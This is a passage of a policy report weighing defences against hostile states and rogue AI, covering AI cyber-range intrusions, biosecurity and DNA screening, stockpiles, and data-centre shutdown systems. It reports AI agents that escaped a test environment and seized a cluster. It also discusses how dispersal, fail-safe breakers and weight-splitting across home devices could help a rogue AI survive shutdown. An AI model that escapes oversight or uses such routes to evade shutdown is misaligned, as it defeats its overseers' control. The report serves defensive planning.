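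The third case involved no attacker. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but computers that had already crashed could not stay on long enough to download a correction. Technicians had to restart many of them in a special mode and delete the bad file, often after finding the key to an encrypted disk. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

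| | Ukraine, 2015 | NotPetya at Maersk, 2017 | CrowdStrike, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | State sabotage of chosen targets | State malware that spread beyond its targets | Supplier's mistake |
| Scale | About 225,000 customers | About 49,000 computers | About 8.5 million computers |
| Time to restore | Up to 6 hours for power, months for full control | 10 days for the main rebuild | About 99 per cent of machines in 10 days |
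| What made it possible | Crews and manual switches | Manual work, server backups and one surviving controller | A simple known fix and access to each machine |

In all three cases, recovery depended mainly on having skilled people on site and something the failure had not damaged. Staff could close a breaker or reinstall Windows without knowing who was responsible. Recovery took ten days in both the Maersk and CrowdStrike cases, even though one involved destructive malware and the other a single bad file. Much of the work in both was getting to so many machines.

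But CrowdStrike's customers did not face an attacker, who can make recovery much harder. The hackers who attacked the Ukrainian distributors tried to obstruct the repairs, which is partly why it took months to regain full control. In December 2016 they attacked again and cut about a fifth of Kyiv's power for roughly an hour, and engineers again restored it by hand.

NotPetya is probably the closest of the three to a rogue AI, because it spread without anyone directing it and damaged its makers' own country. But it could not change its methods when defenders responded, and none of the three cases shows how well a company could rebuild while a capable AI was trying to stop it.

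### How quickly AI can break in

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the hacking skill of advanced AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. One of these, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

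The conditions were easy because the model started with access to a weakly defended network with no active defenders and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview later completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems, in 3 of 10.

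AISI then built Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security and no deliberate route in. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* lists 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

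The models started without a login and had to obtain the administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for the research part of the network. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

Several conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and one of Windows' main password protections, and the network lacked the latest patches. A misconfigured router also let the models pose as machines inside the network and reach protected services directly. The result is therefore stronger evidence against hardening individual machines than against separating networks well.

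The range also had no security team watching, only automatic protection on its machines. Fifteen hours is far longer than the 20 minutes that one organisation in CISA's test needed to disconnect infected computers. Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned that the result does not show that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

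AI-assisted attacks also seem to be becoming more frequent outside the laboratory. The NCSC received more reports of them in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Part of the increase may be because organisations have become quicker to recognise and report them.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Defenders can use the same models. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations early access to Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar one. Anthropic offered $100 million in usage credits, according to CSIS. In June it added about 150 organisations, including power, water and healthcare providers.

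In about the first month, partners used the model to find more than ten thousand software flaws that they or the model rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). By October, Anthropic had counted at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities that partners found between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. That figure came from a survey of some of the partners, and Anthropic thinks the true total is much higher.

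Repairs have gone well where an organisation controls its own code. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older AI model two versions earlier. Anthropic reported that businesses used a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

Open-source projects have been much slower to patch flaws. Volunteers maintain a lot of open-source software, and companies everywhere build it into their products. By May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow its reporting. By 2 November Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws of all severities in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of those flaws, or about 12 per cent.

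Critics think even these figures overstate the project's success. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it strange that developers had patched so few of the flaws and objected that Anthropic would not release the details. The security company VulnCheck, in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, against 37,966 reported findings. That comparison is rather harsh, because most of the findings were not yet public, and 217 is a narrower count than the 629 patches Anthropic knows of. Anthropic also says it misses some fixes that developers make without announcing them.

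A more serious complaint is that the reports create work for maintainers. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and decided that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that it has too few people to check its models' findings. It has started offering maintainers a tool to check them, which shifts some of the work to volunteers.

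Early access helps only if repairs reach users before attackers get a comparable model. AISI estimates that freely downloadable models trail the best ones by 4 to 7 months in hacking. If that holds, attackers could have had a model comparable to April's Mythos Preview by November. At that point, most of the flaws Anthropic had disclosed to open-source projects had no known patch. Where a patch does exist, an electricity company is protected only after installing it.

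Haigh advises organisations to fix flaws within hours. This is sensible for systems exposed to the internet, but both NotPetya and the CrowdStrike failure arrived as software updates, and installing every update everywhere at once leaves a company more exposed to the next bad one. The company could instead install each update on a few machines and wait an hour or two before installing it on the rest. This delay would probably have caught CrowdStrike's mistake, which crashed computers immediately, but not the tampering with M.E.Doc, the software that delivered NotPetya, because the attackers had put a backdoor in its updates weeks before they used it.

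### When attackers find flaws faster than operators fix them

These figures support a serious objection to spending on resilience, which is that money spent on hardening buys less protection each year. An attacker may need only one flaw, so a defender has to fix every flaw that matters, and AI seems to be speeding up the discovery of flaws much more than their repair.

The usual reply is that operators can restore services without finding every flaw. For example, a crew can close a circuit breaker without knowing how the hackers opened it. Haigh's own advice includes being able to isolate and recover systems while keeping critical services running, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports.

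The earlier stress test can show how much this reply is worth. Let *h* be the share of the damage that hardening prevents and *r* the share of the remaining damage that recovery prevents. Then

*e* = 1 − (1 − *h*)(1 − *r*).

If *h* and *r* are both 0.3, *e* is 0.51, close to the 0.5 in the defence tables. If AI becomes so good at finding flaws that *h* falls to zero, *e* falls to 0.3, still slightly above the 0.25 at which resilience stopped being the best choice. But if the same AI also halves the benefit of recovery, *e* falls to 0.15 and the government should move money elsewhere.

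The reply therefore works only if the attacker cannot reach the recovery equipment. A company can keep at least one backup and original copies of its software offline, and give the people who manage backups separate logins from everyone else. These measures are fairly cheap compared with what Maersk lost, and they don't depend on anyone finding flaws before AI does.

A large attack could still overwhelm the people doing the repairs. After the CrowdStrike failure, the affected companies all needed technicians at the same time. An AI that attacked hundreds of companies in one week could cause a similar shortage, with much harder repairs. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* calls for AI-enabled defences that find and fix problems continuously. These defences could ease the shortage but would bring their own risks.

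Recovery also requires finding at least the flaw the attacker used. A company that rebuilds the same system and reconnects it without fixing that flaw can be attacked the same way again. If an AI needs 15.4 hours to break in, as GPT-6.2 Astra did on AISI's range, and the company needs ten days to rebuild, as Maersk did, an attacker that returned immediately each time would keep the system down about 94 per cent of the time. Restoring service in six hours would cut that to about 28 per cent. The company would do better to leave the system disconnected and run the service by hand until investigators had found how the attacker got in.

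## Defences against disease and reserves for long outages

Running a service by hand keeps it going for days or weeks. If the damage lasts longer, or if the attacker spreads a disease instead of breaking into software, people will need vaccines, clean water and food. Buying these supplies is the best candidate for a "no-regrets" policy in the strict sense, because pandemics and storms will come whether or not an AI attack does. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University wants more money for vaccines and hospital readiness whether the next pandemic is natural or man-made, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*.

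A short sum can test the claim. A measure passes on natural hazards alone if

*c* < *p* × *L*,

where *c* is now its cost per year, *p* is the yearly chance of the hazard and *L* is the loss the measure averts when the hazard strikes. Marani and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, studied four centuries of outbreaks. Their work puts the chance of a pandemic as severe as Covid-19 at about 2 per cent in any year. At those odds, each pound of yearly spending has to avert at least £50 of loss per pandemic.

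### Sequencing, masks, air and vaccines

Hospitals usually test a patient for the germs a doctor suspects. In metagenomic sequencing, a laboratory reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can pick up a virus that nobody was looking for. Sharma, Pannu and colleagues (2023), in *Threat Net*, simulated such a system in emergency departments serving 30 per cent of Americans. It would cost $400–800 million a year and have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a virus like the one behind Covid-19 by the time 79 people in the country had caught it.

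That is a simulation, but there is also some real-world evidence. An American programme that tested arriving air travellers found one branch of the Omicron variant 43 days before anyone else in the country reported it. The testers already knew they were looking for a coronavirus, though. Early detection also helps only if somebody acts on it. Chinese scientists published the genome of the new virus in January 2020, but most Western governments waited until March to impose restrictions.

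Protective equipment lets nurses and power station crews keep working before a vaccine exists. Governments stockpile it because in a pandemic everyone tries to buy it at once. Britain's National Audit Office found that the government spent £12.5 billion on protective equipment between February and July 2020, about £10 billion more than the same items would have cost at 2019 prices. Buying that stock in advance at 2019 prices and replacing it every five years would cost about £500 million a year, plus storage. Hospitals could reduce the cost by using the oldest masks in routine work.

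The evidence that masks work is decent but not dramatic. In a large trial in Bangladeshi villages, researchers raised the share of people wearing masks from 13 to 42 per cent, and symptomatic infections fell by about 9 per cent. Respirators filter at least 95 per cent of test particles, yet trials comparing them with surgical masks among health workers have mostly found no clear difference, perhaps because staff don't wear the respirators all the time.

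Cleaner indoor air needs less cooperation. Ventilation replaces the air in a room, filters trap particles, and ultraviolet lamps disable germs. MacNaughton and colleagues (2015) estimated that doubling ventilation in American offices would cost less than $40 per worker per year. They also claimed a productivity gain of $6,500, but they extrapolated it from tests of mental performance, and the full amount is hard to believe. Even without that gain, if a sick day costs an employer $200, preventing one per worker every five years would cover the cost.

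It may not prevent that many, because field results have been mixed. In the 1940s, ultraviolet lamps in Philadelphia schools seemed to cut measles sharply, but later school trials found much less benefit, possibly because the children infected one another elsewhere. More recently, lamps using a shorter wavelength (far-UVC) removed about 98 per cent of airborne bacteria in a test chamber. But a trial of ultraviolet units in Australian care homes, published in 2025, found no significant fall in infections on its main measure.

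Vaccines have the strongest record. Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated that Covid vaccines prevented almost 20 million deaths in their first year. Britain authorised the first fully trialled Covid vaccine 326 days after the virus's genome was published, and much of the world waited far longer for doses. Governments can shorten the wait by developing prototype vaccines for each virus family in advance and by paying factories to keep spare capacity. A modelling study estimated that having a Covid vaccine ready in 100 days would have saved a further 8.3 million lives.

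*Calculating the costs and benefits of advance preparations for future pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) estimates that enough manufacturing capacity to vaccinate 70 per cent of the world within six months would cost $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year afterwards. That averages about $11 billion a year over the first decade, excluding interest. The factories would be useless without an effective vaccine to make, and four decades of research have not produced one for HIV. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million of public money, partly to find vaccines and medicines faster, according to the Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

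The table applies the test at a 2 per cent yearly chance, using the higher figure for sequencing.

| Measure | Yearly cost | Loss it must avert per pandemic | Share of Covid-19's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequencing in American hospitals | $0.8 billion | $40 billion | 0.25% |
| British stock of protective equipment | £0.5 billion | £25 billion | 7% |
| Doubled ventilation in American offices | $40 per worker | $2,000 per worker | 4% |
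| Vaccine capacity for the world | $11 billion | $550 billion | 4% |

The last column uses three different estimates of what Covid-19 cost. The American figure is the $16 trillion in Cutler and Summers (2020), or about $48,000 a person, which includes a monetary value for deaths and illness. The British figure is the £376 billion that the National Audit Office expected the government's measures to cost. The world figure is the International Monetary Fund's estimate of $13.8 trillion in lost output. The rows are therefore only roughly comparable, and the test is harder to pass for Britain and the world because their figures leave out the value of lives lost.

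Sequencing is easily worth its cost if governments act on its warnings, and vaccine capacity also looks worthwhile. Masks are a closer call, although avoiding panic prices would provide £10 billion of the £25 billion that the stockpile must save to break even. If the true chance of a pandemic is 0.5 per cent a year, each measure would have to avert four times as large a share of the loss to break even. For the mask stockpile, that share would be more than a quarter.

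The measures' savings also overlap. A vaccine that arrives in 100 days leaves less for masks to prevent, so testing each purchase separately counts some of the benefit twice. The four shares add up to about 15 per cent, which is a fairer target for the whole package.

### Screening DNA orders

Screening DNA orders is the exception. The manufacturer compares each requested sequence with a list of dangerous ones and checks who the customer is. This can stop somebody from building a pathogen, but it does nothing about a virus that jumps from a bat to a farmer. Its benefit against natural hazards alone is close to zero, so it fails the strict no-regrets test at almost any price, though it can still be a low-regret measure.

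The cost of screening DNA orders is probably modest, but it doesn't fall along with the price of DNA. Gronvall explained to KPBS (2019) that software does most of the screening, but a highly paid employee has to spend time on each near-match. A company that screens carefully therefore has higher costs than one that doesn't.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that deals with part of this problem. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, which have to verify their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA). NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the policy takes full effect in October 2027 and also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. These machines may run only jobs that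 an approved screening system has authorised.

The policy does not cover privately funded buyers or the many synthesisers already in use. 王 reports that Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also worries that a buyer could split an order among suppliers into pieces too short to need screening. The policy applies only in the United States, although Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may adopt American rules to keep access to the market. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) adds that the duties fall on suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily on the developers of AI models that design sequences.

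Those models can also weaken the screening. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes an October 2025 study in which some protein sequences redesigned by AI got past the screening software. The researchers did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and the software companies shipped fixes before publication. The fixes are encouraging, but a screening budget has to cover such repairs every year.

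Nobody yet knows how many attacks screening would stop. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), written for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, sets 2030 targets for more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and for 90 per cent to correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

### The laboratory trial

The value of screening also depends on how many people could turn the DNA into a virus if they got it. People with no laboratory training have usually been unable to, but AI might change that. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest randomised trial so far of whether it does, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

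Researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone with harmless materials on tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models with the safety filters off.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent in the other group, but that gap could have been due to chance. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

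The trial is weaker evidence of safety than the headline suggests. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, but so few people finished that they would probably have missed even a doubling of the odds. They also gave participants a fully equipped laboratory, which made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker. The models date from mid-2025, and GPT-5 became available only in the last two weeks of the trial.

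The best newer evidence comes from *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), which re-examines the same trial using the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In the AI group, 60 people requested DNA for one of the tasks, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as choosing correctly. But only 29 had used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and the others had often gone wrong because of bad advice from the AI. Of those 29, 12 succeeded. Poor lab technique therefore explains only part of the failures, and the 2026 models that the researchers checked no longer made several of the AI's mistakes.

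This is a reanalysis, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. A study reviewed in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate on computer-based biology tasks than novices with only the internet. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warn that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on would-be attackers' lack of laboratory experience. That barrier looks lower than it did in 2025, but nobody has measured how much lower.

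A planner buying sequencing or vaccine capacity can ignore this dispute, because natural pandemics alone justify those purchases. The dispute matters a great deal for screening, which is useful only for stopping people who mean harm.

### When somebody chooses the disease

A natural pandemic usually starts in one place. An attacker could release a pathogen in several cities at once, so sequencing would give much less early warning and there would be less time to make a vaccine. Clean air is the defence this would weaken least, because it is already working before anyone knows there is an outbreak.

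A state that fears infecting its own people could vaccinate them first, but that would be hard to hide, so it may prefer an agent that doesn't spread from person to person, such as anthrax. In 1979 anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Officials blamed bad meat, but investigators later found that the cases lay in a line downwind of a military plant. Against such an agent, antibiotics and filtered air are more useful than the capacity to vaccinate the whole world.

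According to a policy analysis summarised in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), a government can block lone attackers by cutting off information and materials, but it mostly has to deter state programmes.

A rogue AI cannot catch a disease it releases, but for now it would need a human helper to make the pathogen. Hindustan Times reports that when OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures, but people still had to keep the laboratory running. A rogue AI's helper would have to get past the DNA supplier's checks, so screening is more useful against a rogue AI than against a well-equipped state, at least until laboratories can run without people.

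### Power, water and food

The same test works for long outages. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas applied it after the freeze of February 2021, when millions of Texans lost power. They valued the lost electricity at $4.3 billion. If such a freeze comes once a decade, preventing that loss is worth $430 million a year. They estimated that protecting the state's gas wells from cold would cost $85–200 million a year. The wells were only one cause of the failure, but the work would pay for itself even if it prevented only half the loss.

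The value of preparing for rarer disasters is much harder to estimate. A severe solar storm can send currents through long power lines and damage the largest transformers, which take a year or more to replace. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, estimated in 2013 that such a storm could cost North America $0.6–2.6 trillion. Suppose a reserve of spare transformers would avert 5 per cent of the lower figure. One published estimate puts the chance of the storm at 12 per cent per decade, which would justify spending about $380 million a year on the reserve. Another puts it as low as 0.46 per cent per decade, which would justify about $14 million a year. How much to spend therefore depends on a disputed probability, even though "no-regrets" policies were supposed to avoid such disputes.

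Water usually fails soon after power because the pumps stop, as they did across much of Texas. A generator at the waterworks, with fuel and a store of treatment chemicals, can keep the water running. If this costs £1 a year for each person served and the yearly chance of a week-long outage is 1 per cent, the spending is worthwhile when a week of running water is worth more than £100 to each person. Most people would probably pay that much by the third day without it.

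Switzerland requires importers to hold several months' supply of staples such as grain, rice and cooking oil, along with fuel and medicines. This costs a little over ten francs per person per year. The stocks also get some use in ordinary times. In 2018, the government released fuel from them when low water on the Rhine held up barges.

Stored grain is as useful against a rival state as against a rogue AI, because neither can destroy it by hacking. But either could disable the software that tracks the stock and schedules the lorries, so the reserve needs a paper inventory and a plan for handing out food without card payments.

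### The Denkenberger estimates

Several months of grain would not be enough if electricity failed worldwide for a year. David Denkenberger, an engineer who co-founded the non-profit Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), has studied that case for about a decade. Factories would stop making fertiliser, pesticides and fuel. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2024) estimated that yields of the main crops would fall by 15–37 per cent in the first year, while farmers rationed their remaining stocks of these supplies, and by 35–48 per cent once the stocks ran out.

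In *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry compared to artificial general intelligence safety*, Denkenberger, Sandberg, Tieman and Pearce (2021) asked what preparation would be worth. The programme they considered costs about $30 million, far too little to stockpile food for a country. It relies instead on plans, backup communications and research into low-technology substitutes, so that people could quickly learn how to farm and move goods without industry.

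They compared this with spending on AI safety, using two versions of a model that repeatedly draws each uncertain input at random. One version took some of its inputs from a poll at a conference of effective altruists, who try to do the most good per dollar. It gave about 88 per cent confidence that the last dollar of the $30 million would do more good than a dollar spent on AI safety. In the other version, one of the researchers chose the inputs, and the confidence fell to about 50 per cent. Both versions gave about 99 per cent confidence for the first dollar.

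Those figures rest on several assumptions:

- The loss of industry could cause a collapse from which civilisation might never recover.
- A small amount of preparation would noticeably lower the chance of that.
- The main benefit lies in the very long-term future.

None of them has much evidence behind it. No country has lost industry for a year while the rest of the world had lost it too, so the inputs are guesses, and the drop from 88 to 50 per cent shows how much the result depends on who makes them. Denkenberger's organisation also stands to gain from the conclusion. The researchers found that their result held when they set the most important inputs to pessimistic values together, but they accept that errors in the model itself should lower confidence in it. The comparison with AI safety is also dated, because anyone who now thinks AI is more dangerous than people did in 2021 would rate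 AI safety work more highly.

A finance ministry doesn't have to accept any of this to fund the plans. The $30 million comes to $3 million a year over ten years. Even at the lowest estimated probability of a severe solar storm, the spending breaks even if the plans would avert about $6.5 billion of damage, roughly 1 per cent of Lloyd's lower figure for North America. This calculation leaves out the cost of keeping the plans up to date and assumes that officials could find and follow them with the power off.

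## Measures that help against one attacker and hurt against the other

Some defences against a rival state can make an attack by a rogue AI worse. A government that spreads its data centres across the country, so that a rival cannot bomb them all, also makes it harder to switch off a rogue AI running in them. A stock of grain may turn out to be a waste of money, but it is hard to see how it could help either attacker.

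Lists of cautious policies can easily miss this kind of conflict. In 2026 IFP, an American think tank, proposed 23 policies to prepare for AI systems that do AI research themselves. It chose them partly because they would have some benefit even if the dangers never appeared. A policy could meet that criterion and still protect against one attacker while helping the other.

### The sign test

An official can check for this by writing down whether a measure lowers (+) or raises (−) the damage from a rival government's AI, then doing the same for a rogue AI, ignoring the cost of buying the measure. If the signs differ, the measure does not qualify as no-regrets.

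A measure that pays for itself in ordinary times is certain to pass the strict test only if it never makes an attack worse, and a measure with a minus against either attacker doesn't meet that condition. It might still pass if its everyday benefits are large enough to outweigh the extra damage, but its advocates would need figures to show this.

When the signs differ, the choice depends on the odds again. Suppose that exactly one attacker will strike, and that *p* is the chance that it is the rival. A measure prevents *g* of damage if the rival strikes and adds *h* if the rogue AI does. It lowers expected damage when

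*p* > *h* / (*g* + *h*).

If *g* is 20 and *h* is 30, the measure helps only when *p* is above 60 per cent. An official who puts *p* at 65 per cent would accept it, and one who puts it at 40 per cent would not. But if engineers can redesign the measure so that *h* falls to 5, the threshold drops to 20 per cent and both officials can accept it. Redesigning a measure is therefore often more useful than arguing about *p*.

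### Protecting model weights

A developer can protect a model's weights by letting very few people and machines read the file that contains them, and by limiting how fast data can leave the building. If the file is one terabyte and the outgoing connection carries one megabyte a second, copying it out takes almost 12 days. The limit works equally well against a spy and against a model trying to copy itself to an outside server. It suits unreleased models best, because a data centre with millions of customers has to send out data much faster.

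IFP wants American defence and intelligence agencies to agree on guidelines for protecting model weights from theft and to test them in a government facility, as one way to extend America's lead in AI. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) also recommends stronger weight security, but to contain an AI that has escaped human oversight. Weight security itself therefore helps against both attackers.

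The benefit against a rogue AI may be fairly small, though. A limit on copying the weights would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they attacked from inside OpenAI, where, according to IFP, they had broken out of their test environment and taken over a computing cluster.

Secrecy can weaken defences against rogue systems. Somani and colleagues note that detecting dangerous behaviour relies on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little checking by independent evaluators. Security rules that keep outsiders away from a model would reduce that checking further. After the July attack, outsiders challenged OpenAI's first guess at its agents' motive.

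Some secrecy does help against a rogue AI. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written at Los Alamos National Laboratory, criticises developers for training AI on the practices that defenders use to detect malicious behaviour, and compares this to giving an adversary the war plans. A developer should therefore keep the details of its detection methods secret but let outsiders see how its models behave.

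The two aims are compatible if outsiders can examine the model without taking any files away. Inspectors can question it and read its records inside the secure building. Governments can also require developers to report incidents and can protect employees who raise concerns, as both IFP and Somani and colleagues suggest. With these changes, weight security probably deserves a plus in both columns. The inspectors would be new targets for a foreign intelligence service, so there should be few of them.

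### Dispersed and fortified data centres

Generous and colleagues worry that a lead of only a few months in AI could provoke strikes on the leader's AI infrastructure. Dispersing that infrastructure is a sensible answer. If a strike has a 50 per cent chance of destroying a site, a country with one site has a 50 per cent chance of losing everything when a rival strikes it. If it has ten sites and the rival strikes them all, the chance of losing everything is about 0.1 per cent.

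The same arithmetic helps a rogue AI. Suppose operators have a 5 per cent chance of failing to switch off any given site in time, and one working site is enough for the AI to survive. With one site, the AI has a 5 per cent chance of surviving. With ten, it has a 40 per cent chance. (Both sums assume that what happens at one site doesn't affect the others.)

Fortification causes a similar problem. A site with its own generators keeps running after a rival cuts the grid, but this also means the government can't shut down a rogue system there by cutting grid power.

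*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts incidents into three classes, the mildest being those that operators can contain by disrupting a single data centre. Gruetzemacher thinks an incident that has spread further is unlikely to stop at two or three centres. Dispersing computing across sites could by itself move an incident out of the mildest class, because large computing networks often use software that moves work from a failed site to a healthy one. That software may respond to a deliberate shutdown as it would to a bombing, by restarting the rogue AI at another site.

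Engineers can reduce the conflict by making an emergency shutdown stop these transfers too, and by giving each site a cut-off that covers its generators and batteries. Governments can also limit dispersal to the models the country would need in a war, such as those its hospitals and banks rely on, and leave out experimental ones.

Independent suppliers would also help. *The Invisible Backbone*, a paper from the American advocacy group ARI, warns that only a handful of companies build the models that other industries depend on, so a weakness in one model can spread to everything built on it. If hospitals can switch between models from three companies, the government can shut down one company's model and leave the other two running. But a rival state would then have three companies to break into instead of one.

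Even after these changes, dispersal probably hurts slightly against a rogue AI, because ten sites are harder to switch off than one.

### Emergency shutdown systems

Shutdown systems can stop a rogue AI, but they also give a rival state something to attack. If a country had a national switch for its data centres, a hostile state could use it to disrupt banks and military logistics when it invaded, without breaking into any of the data centres.

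Gruetzemacher favours automatic circuit breakers for accidents, such as AI agents reacting to one another too fast for people to follow. These would work like the rules that halt stock trading after a sharp fall. If an AI resists control, he wants officials to authorise increasingly severe steps, first isolating particular systems, then shutting down data centres and networks, and finally cutting off power and production. The last step could harm billions of people, so he generally doesn't want automatic systems to take it.

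He also says that a circuit breaker should fail safe, disconnecting if someone tampers with it. This is the right design against a rogue AI, which would want to disable the breaker and keep running. But a rival may want the disconnection, and could then cause it just by tampering with the breaker.

Switches that need physical presence reduce this conflict. If a switch has no network connection, a rival needs a person at every site it wants to shut down. Gruetzemacher proposes that large power stations and grids keep a manual shutdown that a hacker cannot bypass, and that restarting them should require two people with physical credentials. Smith and colleagues report that some players in RAND's exercise also thought switches would have to be physically built into machines.

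If one guard can trigger a shutdown alone, an attacker could bribe that guard. Suppose a country has 500 switches, each with one guard who has a one in a thousand chance of misusing it in any year. The chance of at least one misuse is 39 per cent a year. If every switch needs two guards, and they act independently, the chance falls to 0.05 per cent. But then one guard who is absent, or whom the AI has deceived, can prevent a shutdown. One guard is probably enough for a single data centre, where a mistaken shutdown does limited harm, but a regional grid should have two.

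### How long society can bear a shutdown

Leaders may not use a shutdown system if they think the outage would be a disaster. Gruetzemacher suggests setting the threshold for each level of shutdown at roughly the damage the shutdown itself would do. When officials are unsure whether the threat is real, this becomes a sum. If *q* is the probability that it is real, *D* is the damage a shutdown would prevent and *S* is the damage it would cause, they should act when

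*q* > *S* / *D*.

If *D* is 100 and *S* is 40, officials need to be more than 40 per cent sure before acting. If backup power, food reserves and manual procedures cut *S* to 20, the threshold falls to 20 per cent. Spending on resilience therefore makes a shutdown system more useful. It also leads to more false alarms, because a government that acts whenever it is 20 per cent sure will often be wrong. Officials should test their estimate of *S* before they rely on it.

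*S* is probably rising. ARI's *The Invisible Backbone* cites a 2024 survey in which 64 per cent of American federal employees and 51 per cent of state and local employees used AI at least several times a week. Banks have relied on AI to detect fraud for over a decade, and energy companies use it to predict when grid equipment will need maintenance. A bank that suddenly lost its fraud detection might have to choose between blocking card payments and accepting more theft. It could avoid that choice by keeping a simpler system ready, with fixed rules such as a limit on each payment.

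The government also cannot be sure how long a shutdown will last. Gruetzemacher argues that lifting it before the AI is gone means starting over. He imagines an AI that splits its weights among thousands of home devices and leaves a small program to monitor the news and restart it when the authorities appear to be relaxing their controls. This is speculative, and he admits that the restarted AI might run very slowly. But if investigators had to search for such copies, the outage could last for weeks, so a one-afternoon drill without data centres is not enough.

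The most drastic network shutdown would be to turn off the internet. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines several ways to do it. One is to stop the root servers of the domain name system, which converts website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the twelve organisations that run these servers have their headquarters in the United States. Most lookups would fail after about a day, once stored copies had expired, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

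Another way to shut down the internet is to make the largest network operators withdraw the routes that tell traffic where to go, but most of these operators are probably outside the United States. Physically disconnecting the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and some important undersea cables would disrupt most traffic. None of these methods would remove the AI, and people would have to hunt for it without the internet. A shutdown might therefore help or hurt against a rogue AI, but it would clearly hurt against a rival state, because the government would be causing the disruption the rival wanted.

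### AI-run defences and weapons

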